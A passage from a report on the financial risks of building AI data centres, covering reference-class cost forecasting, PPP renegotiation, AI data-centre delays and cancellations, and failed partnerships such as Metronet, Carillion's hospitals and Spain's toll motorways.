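Reference-class forecasting uses such records to correct a plan. The forecaster picks a set of similar finished projects (the reference class), lists how far each missed its estimate, and works out how much extra money would have been enough for, say, eight out of ten of them. An annex for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission applies the method to nuclear power. Among 128 pressurised-water reactors, the average overrun was 95 percent and the median 47 percent.

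The choice of reference class can affect a cost forecast more than the calculation itself. For a $10 billion campus, applying the average overrun for solar projects gives a final cost of $10.1 billion, while the nuclear average gives $22 billion. AI campuses would be a better reference class, but Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* notes that extensive global benchmarks for AI data centres do not exist yet.

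The example below therefore uses ten invented campuses, whose final costs differed from their estimates by −10, −5, 0, 0, 5, 10, 20, 35, 75 and 200 percent. The median overrun is 7.5 percent and the average is 33 percent. The new campus has about an even chance of staying within a budget of $10.75 billion, an eight-in-ten chance with $13.5 billion, and a nine-in-ten chance with $17.5 billion. In this example, the sponsors promise to pay the first $1.5 billion of any overrun and the state promises to pay the rest.

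| Past result applied to the new campus | Final cost ($ billion) | Sponsors pay extra | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four campuses at or below budget | 9.0 to 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 percent over | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 percent over | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20 percent over | 12.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 35 percent over | 13.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 75 percent over | 17.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 200 percent over | 30.0 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
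| Average of all ten | 13.3 | 0.75 | 2.7 |

The state pays nothing in six out of ten cases, and more than two-thirds of its average cost comes from one campus. If that campus had overrun by 400 percent instead of 200, the median and the sponsors' bill would not change, but the state's average cost would rise from $2.7 billion to $4.7 billion. A party in the last-loss position therefore cares most about the largest overruns, for which the record has the fewest observations.

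The state also has the most to lose from missing data. If the owners of the campus with the largest overrun had abandoned it and never published a final cost, the recorded average overrun in the class would fall to 14 percent, and the state would estimate its expected cost at about $0.9 billion.

If the state capped its promise at $8 billion, its average cost would fall substantially, to $1.65 billion, but the worst campus would stay unfinished unless someone else paid for the rest.

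### Where to start counting

In April 2026 the developer Related Digital secured financing for a $16 billion Oracle campus in Michigan. It had put the cost at $7 billion when it announced the project in 2025, and its spokesperson did not respond to questions about the discrepancy (Tolomia, 2026). The project is 129 percent over budget before completion if measured against the announced cost, but has no overrun yet if measured against the cost at financing. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase comes from higher prices and how much from a bigger campus.

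The main dispute over Flyvbjerg's figures concerns this starting point, or baseline. Suppose planners estimate a project's cost at 7 when they announce it, 10 when the owner decides to invest and 12 when the builder signs, and the finished project costs 13. The overrun is 86, 30 or 8 percent, depending on the baseline. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018) that Flyvbjerg's transport figures start too early, before anyone has settled the design, so later additions to a project look like mistakes in estimating its cost. They also rejected his view that planners' bias, or outright misrepresentation, explains most of the overruns.

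Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, replied that their critics mixed inconsistent baselines and relied on data that left out extreme cases. They also argued that scope changes are not the root cause of overruns, because optimistic planners underestimate how much will change. The book's overruns are measured from the final investment decision and exclude inflation, which answers part of the objection. Measuring from earlier business cases would give larger overruns.

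A guarantor can avoid much of this argument by measuring the overrun from the estimate on which it based its promise. In the example, a state that signed at the investment decision faces a 30 percent overrun, regardless of the terms in the builder's later contract.

Missing projects are a harder problem. The 2022 IT study left out terminated projects, because organisations seldom record their final cost. Its researchers approached 367 firms, and 29 supplied data. They expect the missing projects to be worse than those in the sample, which is plausible, since a firm that tracks its costs carefully probably also controls them better. The bias could run the other way for public works, where troubled projects attract auditors and leave the fullest records. Outsiders can't easily check, because Flyvbjerg's database is not freely accessible.

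### Whether the customers come

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects. New railways carried about half the passengers their planners had forecast, while roads on average carried slightly more traffic than forecast. But traffic on about 100 toll roads averaged only 77 percent of the forecast, according to Robert Bain's *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (2009). Bidders for a toll road have a reason to be optimistic, since the firm with the highest traffic forecast can offer the best terms and win.

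Later work with Flyvbjerg's data extended the comparison to more types of project. ENR's *Study* reports average shortfalls of 34 percent for rail and 58 percent for bus rapid transit, while forecasts for roads, bridges and power plants were fairly accurate. The samples are small, and Välilä's *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (2024) notes that the bus figure is based on six projects. Some forecasts are also too low. For example, traffic on Denmark's Great Belt bridge exceeded its forecast by 90 percent, about twice the bridge's percentage cost overrun.

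Välilä's main objection is that a project can miss its cost and demand forecasts and still be worth building. Across 1,603 projects, costs averaged 1.43 times the estimate and first-year demand averaged 0.83 of the forecast. Välilä, who works at the European Investment Bank, applied those errors to 1,000 simulated projects. He assumed a working life of 25 years and first-year benefits between 10 and 50 percent of the expected building cost. Benefits exceeded the cost in 87.5 percent of the simulations, though the model leaves out running costs.

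That result depends heavily on the 25-year life. AI chips will not last nearly that long, so errors that a railway can recover from over decades could make a chip purchase lose money. At Välilä's interest rates of 4 and 10 percent, a 25-year project with average errors breaks even if it was expected to return about 11 or 19 percent of its cost in the first year. With the same errors, a five-year asset would need an expected first-year return of about 39 or 45 percent.

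Nobody seems to have published a comparison of forecast and actual use of AI computing. Take-or-pay contracts make one hard to compile, because a data centre can be fully leased even if its tenant has misjudged customer demand.

Requests for electricity give a rough idea of how inflated plans can be. By April 2026 large users had asked the main Texas grid operator for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand, and data centres accounted for over 87 percent of that. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, consider 311 gigawatts of the requests to be phantom demand. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-centre construction. Nationally, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 241 gigawatts of planned data centres at the end of 2025, of which only a third were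 under active development, according to CIO Dive. A utility that built power plants to meet every request would repeat the railway planners' mistake of overestimating demand, and its other customers might have to pay for the excess plants.

### PPPs against ordinary procurement

Advocates of PPPs say that private partners finish on time and on budget more often than public ones. Britain's National Audit Office tested this in *PFI: Construction Performance* (2003), a report on the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), the country's programme of PPPs for projects such as hospitals, roads and prisons. Of 37 PFI projects, 22 percent had cost the public more than the contract price and 24 percent were late. A 1999 survey of conventional public projects had found 73 percent over budget and 70 percent late. PFI did worse in the office's next report on the subject, in 2009, with 35 percent of projects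 above the contract price and 31 percent late.

These figures use the signed contract as their baseline, but a PPP contract can cost more from the start. Frédéric Blanc-Brude, Hugh Goldsmith and Timo Välilä (2006) studied European roads partly financed by the European Investment Bank. Before construction began, the agreed cost of a PPP road was on average 24 percent higher than that of a comparable conventional road. That is roughly as much as conventional roads tend to run over budget later.

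Suppose conventional roads have a contract price of 100 but cost 124 on average, while a PPP road has a contract price of 124 and costs exactly that. An auditor will find that the PPP kept to its budget and the conventional roads on average did not, even though the public paid the same on average for both. The PPP gives the government a more certain price, but not a lower one. That certainty can be valuable to a small town whose budget a single overrun would wreck, but much less so to a national treasury.

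The evidence that PPPs lower the final bill, including the cost of finance, is mixed. A 2007 study for Infrastructure Partnerships Australia, an industry body that favours PPPs, compared 21 PPPs with 33 conventional projects. PPP contracts worth A$4.9 billion overran by A$58 million, or about 1 percent, and conventional ones worth A$4.5 billion overran by A$673 million, or about 15 percent. The PPPs' advantage was larger when the study measured from the earliest estimates, and a premium in the price at signing cannot explain that. But governments tend to pick well-defined projects for PPPs, and those would probably have gone better under any contract. In the Netherlands, Stefan Verweij and Ingmar van Meerkerk (2021) also found smaller cost increases after signing in PPPs than in ordinary design-and-build contracts, but their comparison does not show whether the PPPs had higher prices at signing.

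A government that buys computing time at a fixed price from a data centre still under construction will probably pay a similar premium. The premium is worth paying only if the supplier can absorb an overrun, and a thinly funded special-purpose vehicle may be unable to do so.

### Late and cancelled AI data centres

The most widely repeated estimate of delays, from Sightline Climate (2026), is that 30 to 50 percent of the data centre capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 will open late. The firm, which tracks 777 data centres of more than 50 megawatts, found that developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts for the year but that only about 5 gigawatts were under construction in March. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months. In 2025, 26 percent of capacity was late. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes the same range to a firm called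 Currence, but its totals match Sightline's exactly, so it should not count as a separate estimate.

Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the estimate. They found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, and argue that Sightline's list leans towards speculative announcements that no careful analyst would have expected to open in 2026. Their own forecast of how much the large cloud companies would finish building for themselves in North America by the end of the year had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. Both firms sell data, and neither publishes enough of it for outsiders to settle the disagreement. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a separate analysis of satellite images by the firm SynMax, which suggests delays of more than three months at about 40 percent of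 US sites due in 2026. The companies deny this.

Both sides agree that delays are common among newer developers. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a campus for the neocloud Nebius in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that it took ten or eleven. Late equipment added two months, and fitting the cooling and electrical systems took far longer than putting up the walls. The overrun of at least 150 percent is far above the 61 percent average for pressurised-water reactors, yet ten months is very fast for a data centre, because percentage overruns depend partly on how ambitious the original schedule was.

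Power supply caused the longest delay in their account. Oracle's New Mexico campus, built for OpenAI's Stargate programme, depends on gas from a pipeline that has not been built. In March 2026 the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects no power before 2029. Elsewhere, new grid connections can take seven to ten years, and one small transformer component now takes three to five years to arrive. Labour is also short. Iacobacci finds in *US Data Centre Boom Raises Costs Across Construction Markets* that construction costs in the main data-centre regions are rising about twice as fast as the national average.

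Local opposition accounts for most of the cancellations on record. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites the publication Heatmap's count of two cancelled US projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. Of the 16, local governments formally refused seven and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew five. Data Center Watch counts delayed projects as well as blocked ones, so its totals are higher. It found at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and 45 worth $68 billion in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

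About 95 percent of the pressurised-water reactors finished late, compared with 26 percent of the data-centre capacity due in 2025. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The comparison with reactors makes data centres look somewhat better than they are, because developers can wait to announce an opening date until most of the uncertainty has gone, and projects that never broke ground may not be counted.

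The loss also depends on when a project stops. SemiAnalysis finds that most cancelled projects had not ordered equipment or secured a grid connection, so their developers lost little beyond planning costs and perhaps a deposit on land. The loss is much larger when a finished hall has no electricity, because its owner pays interest on the building while any chips already bought lose value.

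## Audits and case histories of failed public-private partnerships

When a project costs too much or attracts too few customers, the parties often change the contract so that the project can continue. A few projects collapse instead, and auditors and courts then record who paid.

### How often the parties reopen a contract

The largest count of renegotiations comes from *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch 2004), which covers more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. In a concession, a company runs a public service for a set period and usually earns its income from users. Guasch counted a renegotiation only when the parties significantly changed terms such as prices, investment or length in a way the contract had not provided for, which excludes routine price reviews.

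Companies and governments renegotiated 30 percent of the concessions, or 41.5 percent excluding telecommunications. The share was 55 percent in transport and 74 percent in water, but only about 10 percent in electricity. On average, the first changes came 2.2 years into contracts meant to last 15 to 30 years. A later update, which Benitez cites in slides for the International Transport Forum, gives higher shares of 78 percent in transport, 92 percent in water and 41 percent in electricity. The shares may be higher partly because the contracts had had more time to change.

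Operators requested renegotiation in 61 percent of cases, governments in 26 percent, and both jointly in the rest. Prices rose in 62 percent of renegotiated contracts and fell in 19 percent. Operators got more time to make promised investments in 69 percent and a longer contract in 38 percent. Contract theory predicts this pattern when firms bid low and expect to recover the money later, although a bad forecast or a currency crisis could also lead an honest bidder to renegotiate.

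Guasch's figures probably make competitive bidding look worse than it is. Outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46 percent of the contracts awarded by competitive tender and 8 percent of those that governments negotiated directly with one company. Guasch suggests that companies in direct talks get such good terms that they have little left to ask for. But most of the directly negotiated contracts were in energy, where renegotiation was rare, while transport and water contracts usually went to tender. If contracts had been renegotiated at the average rate for their sector, however they were awarded, the shares would have been about 51 percent for tendered contracts and 20 percent for directly negotiated ones, so the mix of sectors accounts for most of the gap. The same caution applies to his finding that renegotiation was much rarer where a regulator already existed (17 percent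 against 61 percent).

Renegotiation is common outside Latin America too. Benitez lists Portugal, India and South Africa, and gives a renegotiation rate of 40 percent for highway contracts in the United States. In Latin America, the book chapter *Renegotiations* (2014) reports that by 2006 Chilean governments and operators had renegotiated 47 of the 50 concessions that the public works ministry awarded between 1992 and 2005. It also reports that Mexican taxpayers paid more than $8 billion after the country renegotiated its first private highways.

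Outright cancellation is much rarer. PPIAF, an advisory body that the World Bank hosts, cites Guasch's figure of 48 cancellations among 2,485 projects worldwide between 1990 and 2001, or about 2 percent. Nineteen of the 48 were toll roads.

Guasch attributes the low rates in telecommunications and energy to competition. An operator that threatens to walk away has little leverage if others can supply the same service. For the same reason, a ministry that rents computing time from one of several cloud companies is in a much stronger position than one that has paid for a single data centre or power plant that no one else could finish or replace.

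The cases below come from the small group that failed badly enough to leave a public record. They can show how a loss passed from one party to another, but not how often that happens, because guarantees that never fall due don't lead to inquiry reports. Britain alone signed about 700 PFI contracts, most of which never collapsed.

### Metronet: a guarantee for 95 percent of the debt

In 2003 London Underground, the public company that runs the city's metro, gave private companies 30-year contracts to maintain and modernise its tracks, trains and stations. Metronet won two of the three contracts, covering nine lines, and expected to spend £8.7 billion in the first seven and a half years. The National Audit Office's *The failure of Metronet* (2009) sets out how the parties divided the risks.

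Each of Metronet's two operating companies had to absorb the first £50 million of extra cost in each seven-and-a-half-year period. Above that, the public side paid for any spending that an independent arbiter judged economic and efficient, and Metronet paid for waste. Metronet financed itself with up to £2.65 billion of debt and £350 million of shareholders' money. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, guaranteed 95 percent of the debt. The Department for Transport signed no guarantee, but it assured the lenders that it would not stand by if London Underground could not meet its obligations.

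The five companies that owned Metronet were also its main suppliers, and they did not have to compete for the work. A shareholder could therefore lose money on its shares and still earn money on its supply contract. The suppliers also knew more about costs than Metronet's managers did.

By March 2005 Metronet had finished none of the eight stations then due, and several early stations cost more than three times the bid. Its forecast net overspend rose from £62 million in October 2005 to £1.2 billion four months later and £1.8 billion by March 2007. In June 2007 Metronet asked the arbiter for more money, including £551 million for the coming year at one of its two companies. On 16 July he provisionally allowed £121 million. Two days later Metronet entered administration, a form of insolvency in which an outside manager keeps the business running.

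London could not close most of its metro while the creditors argued, so TfL opened a £900 million loan facility for the administrators, who faced a weekly deficit of around £13 million, according to the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Second Report*. In February 2008 London Underground bought 95 percent of the outstanding debt, using £1.7 billion from the Department for Transport. Much of the borrowed money had paid for real improvements, so the auditors put the taxpayers' direct loss at between £170 million and £410 million.

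The shareholders lost their £350 million. The banks had lent £627 million and stood to lose £31 million, but they had already earned £11 million in interest margin and about £19 million in fees, so they came close to breaking even before their own costs.

The government had counted on the lenders to watch Metronet closely, but UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on failure of Metronet* (2010) concluded that the promise to cover 95 percent of the debt had undermined that assumption. The guarantee also weakened public oversight. In 2005 London Underground let Metronet skip the arbiter's annual report, partly because it feared he would approve extra costs that the public would have to pay. In the year after the £1.2 billion forecast, Metronet spent another £1.1 billion, and the auditors estimate that about a tenth of it was wasted.

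The auditors blamed Metronet's failure on its poor governance and leadership, so the guarantee was probably not the main cause. Tube Lines, which held the third contract, also relied mostly on debt, but it put its major work out to tender and had to absorb the first £200 million of extra cost. It outlasted Metronet, although TfL bought it out in 2010 after a dispute over the price of the next period's work.

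### Carillion: two unfinished hospitals

Carillion, one of Britain's largest construction and services companies, was building two PFI hospitals when it went into liquidation on 15 January 2018, the Midland Metropolitan near Birmingham and the Royal Liverpool. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the rescue of Carillion’s PFI hospital contracts* (2020) covers both projects.

Each hospital had its own SPV. The two SPVs were to raise a total of £57 million from shareholders, £395 million from lenders and £215 million from the government. Each had hired Carillion at an agreed price, and the hospital's public owner would begin paying its regular charge only when the building was ready. On paper, Carillion carried the construction risk. The National Audit Office (2018) reported that, even before the collapse, Carillion had estimated losses for 2017 of £83 million on Liverpool and £48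 million on the Midland Metropolitan.

The SPVs had very little spare money because they had passed the risk to their builder. When the builder collapsed, the risk returned to the SPVs, which could not pay for it. In Liverpool, the work had looked nearly complete until the engineering firm Arup found that the structure needed major strengthening, which meant stripping out new fittings, pipes and wiring on three floors. Further checks found faults in the fire protection and the cladding.

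The government twice refused to rescue the SPVs. Ministries feared that a rescue would set a precedent for other PFI contracts, and that statisticians would then count all PFI debt as national debt. The ministries looked for new private investors but found none willing to take responsibility for faults in Carillion's work. The hospitals' owners therefore ended both contracts in 2018 and finished the buildings with public money.

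| January 2020 forecast, in real terms | Midland Metropolitan | Royal Liverpool |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost to build and run | £686 million | £746 million |
| New cost to build and run | £988 million | £1,063 million |
| Public share of the new cost | £709 million (up 3 percent) | £739 million (down 1 percent) |
| Private loss | £279 million | £324 million |

Construction costs nearly doubled, but the public bill hardly changed. Investors, insurers and Carillion had already spent money on the buildings, which the public would have repaid through 30 years of charges under the PFI contracts. Ending the contracts removed nearly all of that obligation, and the saving roughly paid for the extra work.

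These figures make the outcome look better than it was. They are forecasts, and the public side had agreed to pay for hidden defects that surfaced later. The Midland Metropolitan opened only in October 2024, more than two years after the auditors' forecast date, so its final cost was very likely higher. The figures also leave out the years that patients spent in the old buildings. The Midland hospital's owner believed that a rescue would have finished the work 18 months sooner.

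Liverpool also shows why termination payments are hard to get right. The contract entitled the lenders to compensation that depended largely on the cost of completing the hospital, which nobody yet knew. In September 2018 the government settled for £42 million, based on an estimated completion cost of £117 million. The lenders and their advisers had supplied the information behind that estimate. Four months later the estimate was £164 million, and by 2020 it was £293 million. If each extra pound of completion cost had cut the payment by a pound, the lenders would have been owed nothing once the estimate reached £159 million.

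### Spain: a state that owed the value of empty roads

Spain granted concessions for a series of toll motorways around 2000, several of them near Madrid. Traffic was far below the forecasts, at 16 percent of the expected level on the R-3 and R-5, according to Lux. Land also cost much more than planned after courts raised the compensation for its owners.

The operators carried the risk of low traffic only while the contracts lasted. If a concession ended early, Spanish law made the state liable for the cost of the land and works that the operator had not yet written off, even if the operator had gone bankrupt.

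Parliament first tried to keep the companies in business with a 2010 law that created compensation for them, but later budgets did not fund it. The operators sued, and the Supreme Court refused to hold the state liable for parliament's omission (Lozano Cutanda, 2019, *Se cierran las vías jurídicas para que las concesionarias de autopistas quebradas*). By then the state had already taken over the nine motorways. A public company, SEITT, now runs them under an agreement described in the official gazette (BOE, 2026).

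Calculating the liability has taken longer than building the roads. The contract for one motorway ended in July 2018, but the cabinet approved the state's final liability only in July 2025 (BOE, 2025). The cabinet had set a calculation method in 2019, and the transport ministry announced the first results, for the R-3, R-4, R-5 and AP-41, at the end of 2021 (Mitma, 2021). Weeks later the Supreme Court partly upheld the operators' objections, and the government had to change its approach, according to a 2025 BOE notice.

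The dispute has continued through 2026. In July the Supreme Court annulled the calculation for two motorways, according to Qué!'s *El Supremo obliga al Gobierno a pagar a Sacyr por el rescate* (2026). Economía Digital's *El Supremo da la razón a Sacyr* (2026) reports that the court complained that the process had lasted more than a decade and told the government to settle without further delay. In October the court also annulled the figure for the R-2, according to Economía Digital's *El Supremo reabre la factura del rescate de la R-2* (2026).

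By July 2026 the state had paid a provisional €1,684 million for the nine roads, according to La República's *El Tribunal Supremo da la razón a Sacyr* (2026). Lux puts the bailout at more than €5 billion, but that figure comes from press reports from 2012 and 2016, before the state had paid most of the compensation. The private side lost money too. Investment funds that had bought the bank debt of the M-12, near Madrid's airport, tried to recover €283 million from the road's builder, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim, according to Economía Digital's *OHLA gana la batalla por la autopista de Barajas* (2026).

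### Brisbane: investors paid and the tunnel stayed open

Like the Spanish roads, the Clem Jones Tunnel (Clem7) in Brisbane, Australia, drew far less traffic than forecast, but the outcome was very different. Its operator, RiverCity Motorway, raised A$690 million from shareholders in 2006 and borrowed most of the rest. The engineering firm AECOM had forecast about 60,000 vehicles a day soon after opening and around 100,000 later. After the tunnel opened in March 2010, fewer than 30,000 vehicles a day used it.

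The company failed in February 2011, owing about A$1.3 billion. The city council had contributed to the construction cost, but it had not guaranteed the debt and did not step in. Receivers, who act for the lenders, kept the tunnel open and sold it in 2013 for A$618 million. The sale repaid less than half of the debt, and the shareholders lost almost everything. AECOM later agreed to pay A$280 million to settle claims over the forecast.

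Drivers noticed very little because running a finished tunnel costs much less than building one. Even low toll revenue covered the running costs, and a buyer could make a profit at the lower price, so no official had to choose between paying the creditors and closing the road. A half-built hospital, by contrast, earns nothing until someone spends more money on it.

A completed data hall with power and a tenant would resemble the tunnel, and a shell waiting for its grid connection would resemble the hospital. The comparison fits the building better than the chips, because the chips would lose much of their value during a receivership of nearly three years.

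### Edinburgh: a wall that nobody checked

On 29 January 2016, about nine tonnes of masonry fell from an outside wall of Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh during a storm. Pupils had not yet arrived, and nobody was hurt. A private consortium had built the school about a decade earlier under a PPP contract and was still responsible for maintaining it. Checks found similar faults in other schools under the same contract, and in April the council closed 17 of them. None of the cases in this section tests whether private finance makes buildings less safe.

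The council commissioned an independent inquiry from the architect John Cole, who reported in February 2017. Steel ties were supposed to hold the walls' inner and outer layers together across a gap, and each tie had to reach at least 50 millimetres into the mortar. Many did not, and some walls also lacked other fixings. The bricklayers' supervisors and the main contractor's site managers should have caught this but did not, and the outer layer hid the ties as it rose.

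Several other parties could have checked the brickwork. An independent certifier confirmed that the schools were complete, but the role did not involve close inspection. Building-control officers, who check that plans and works meet the regulations, visited only at intervals. The council had no inspector of its own on site because it had passed responsibility for quality to the consortium.

Cole saw no reason why a well-managed privately financed project could not produce sound buildings. But he concluded that the way the parties had run this PPP increased the risk of poor construction, largely because no independent inspector had examined the work, and he urged public bodies to appoint their own inspectors. Surveyors found similar faults at Scottish schools built by other consortia.

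The financial penalties worked more or less as intended. The council withheld payments for the closed schools, and the consortium paid for the repairs. But the penalties came too late to protect anyone standing under the wall. By Hart's argument, a consortium that must maintain a building for decades should want it well built. In Edinburgh, however, the bricklayers kept the savings from careless work, and their client learned of the fault years after they had left.

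The Royal Liverpool Hospital project had a similar gap. Its investors released money based on technical advisers' reports, which the National Audit Office found tracked progress against the plan but gave no assurance about the design. Officials and others involved told the auditors that Carillion may have bid too little to meet the specification. That would link the low price to the unsafe work, but the auditors did not investigate the design process and could not confirm it.

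When contracts expire and the public takes over the buildings, their condition gives a wider check on quality. The National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020) found that four of nine authorities it surveyed were dissatisfied with the condition of the buildings they received. Nine responses are too few to estimate how common dissatisfaction is, and no one asked the same question about buildings that had always been publicly managed.

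These cases are relevant to the physical safety of a data centre, where the equivalent of a short wall tie would be a poor cable joint or a gap in a fire barrier behind a finished panel. A lender's progress report would probably miss both defects. None of the inquiries involved anything like the testing of an AI model.

### Why the loss fell where it did

| Case | What the public side had promised creditors | Public loss | Private loss |
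|---|---|---|---|
| Metronet | 95 percent of the debt | £170–410 million | £350 million of equity and 5 percent of the debt |
| Carillion's hospitals | A payment that shrank as the cost of completion rose | About 1 percent more than planned, and years of delay | At least £603 million |
| Spanish motorways | The unrecovered value of land and works | €1,684 million paid so far, with court cases open | Equity and part of the debt |
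| Clem7 | No debt guarantee | No rescue cost | Most of the equity and more than half of the debt |

Too few cars used the roads in both Spain and Brisbane, but who bore the losses differed, mostly because of what creditors had been promised. Spanish law tied compensation to what the roads had cost, so taxpayers paid. Brisbane's lenders could recover only what a buyer would pay.

The earlier example of a $10 billion data centre shows how much the wording matters. Shareholders have put in $2 billion and lenders $8 billion. The tenant leaves, the site's value falls to $5 billion, and the government ends the contract and takes the site. Assume the operator has written off $1 billion of the cost.

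| Termination rule | Government pays | Government loses | Lenders lose | Shareholders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value of the site | $5.0 billion | 0 | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 95 percent of the debt | $7.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Cost not yet written off | $9.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 0 | $1.0 billion |

The total loss is $5 billion in every row. Under the last rule, even the shareholders recover half of their money, so they have less reason to avoid a bad site. This rule is especially dangerous for AI chips because their market value can fall much faster than their accounting value. But the market-value rule requires someone to find a buyer or agree on a price, which may be hard when many similar sites fail at once.

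Whether a service can be interrupted also matters, but mainly because it affects when the government has to pay. Metronet's trains had to run the next morning, which explains the £900 million facility. The much larger debt payment followed from the guarantee. At the hospitals, the old buildings still worked, so the government could refuse a rescue, and did. Refusing would be harder if ministries had already moved critical work into a single data centre, whatever the terms of the contract.

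Private parties can absorb a loss only if they have the money. Carillion bore the construction risk under its contracts until it failed. The public was fortunate that investors and insurers had put hundreds of millions of pounds into the buildings by then. If the SPVs had collapsed at the start of the work, much less private money would have been available to absorb the overrun.

### What governments changed, and whether it worked

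Governments responded by improving their accounting and limiting their commitments, and Britain ended its programme. The evidence that these changes prevented losses is weak, because countries usually adopted several at once and during a wider slump in private infrastructure finance.

In 2004 Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, ruled that a government could leave a PPP off its books if the private partner bore the construction risk and either the demand risk or the risk that the facility would be unavailable. Under stricter rules that took effect in 2014, a government that guarantees most of a project's finance normally has to record the asset and the debt as its own.

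Such rules can make a government less willing to rescue a failed partnership. Fear of reclassification was one of the British government's stated reasons for refusing to rescue Carillion's hospitals. The rules can also be applied too late to matter. According to the Transport Committee, British statisticians reclassified Metronet as part of the public sector in September 2007, two months after it had failed. The rules also tempt governments to transfer risks that private firms cannot control, such as traffic, just to keep a road off the public balance sheet.

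Some countries limit how much governments can commit to PPPs. Under Brazil's 2004 PPP law, states and cities that spent more than 1 percent of their revenue on PPP payments could lose federal guarantees and transfers. Congress raised the limit to 3 percent in 2009 and 5 percent in 2012. A limit that rises so quickly restrains little, but lawmakers at least had to vote for each increase, which they seldom do for an implicit promise of rescue.

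The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank offer a tool, whose second version dates from 2019, for estimating these exposures. As Lux describes it, officials list all future payments under their PPPs, test them under bad scenarios, estimate contingent liabilities such as termination payments, and add the results to their debt forecasts. The tool can identify a risk before a government signs, but the government can still accept it. The Fund's reviews of public investment find that the quality of a country's institutions predicts results better than whether delivery is public or private.

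The World Bank's *Managing Public-Private Partnership (PPP) Renegotiation* recommends that someone outside the purchasing agency review any large addition made in a renegotiation and that the budget show its cost. Guasch proposed holding firms to their bids even if they abandon the project, charging them a fee to request changes, and demanding larger deposits from firms that bid suspiciously low. These measures address the right incentive, but a minister can still overrule an independent reviewer.

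Spain changed its termination rule in 2015. When a new concession fails through the operator's fault, the state now bases its payment on what bidders offer for the remaining contract, which is close to the market-value method in the table above. The nine motorways fall under the older rule, so their long litigation doesn't show how the new one performs.

Britain stopped signing new PFI contracts in 2018 but remained liable under the existing ones. In 2020 the National Audit Office counted 72 contracts in England due to end within seven years, with assets worth about £3.9 billion. Learning from Carillion's failure, the government also began asking important suppliers for plans that would let others take over their services if they failed. The government returned to PPPs in its November 2025 budget, which announced a new model for some neighbourhood health centres.

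## Studies of whether debt and deadlines reduce safety

Nobody knows whether the wall in Edinburgh would have been sounder if the council had hired the bricklayers itself. To learn whether money or deadlines affect safety, researchers compare one firm's good years with its bad ones, firms that an outside event put under pressure with firms it didn't affect, or patients whose care providers had different owners mainly because of where the patients lived.

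### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines suit this kind of study because a serious accident is hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and tested whether an airline had more accidents after a year of low profits. She measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. She controlled for flight length, each airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in air safety over the period.

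In Rose's sample, an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with its own record, which makes it hard to attribute the result to some managers being good at both profits and safety.

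The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. She suggests that large carriers may raise money more easily, or that the regulator may watch them more closely. Several earlier studies also found little connection between finances and accidents, but they covered only the main domestic carriers over short periods. The airlines in Rose's larger sample averaged little more than one accident a year, so the earlier studies could easily have missed an effect of this size.

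These results concern profit, and the evidence on airline debt is weaker. Rose also tested whether interest coverage, the ratio of an airline's earnings to its interest payments, predicted lesser safety incidents. It added almost no predictive power overall, and small airlines with better coverage reported more incidents. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, cite a 1997 airline study by Dionne and co-authors that found some link between debt and accidents, but only at carriers whose debts exceeded their assets, as Shavell's model of the operator with little to lose would predict.

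The relation may not be linear either. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, an accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. Airlines close to their goal were therefore the least safe. One plausible reason is that a small saving on maintenance can help such an airline reach its goal, whereas an airline far below its goal would still miss it.

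### Debt and injuries at work

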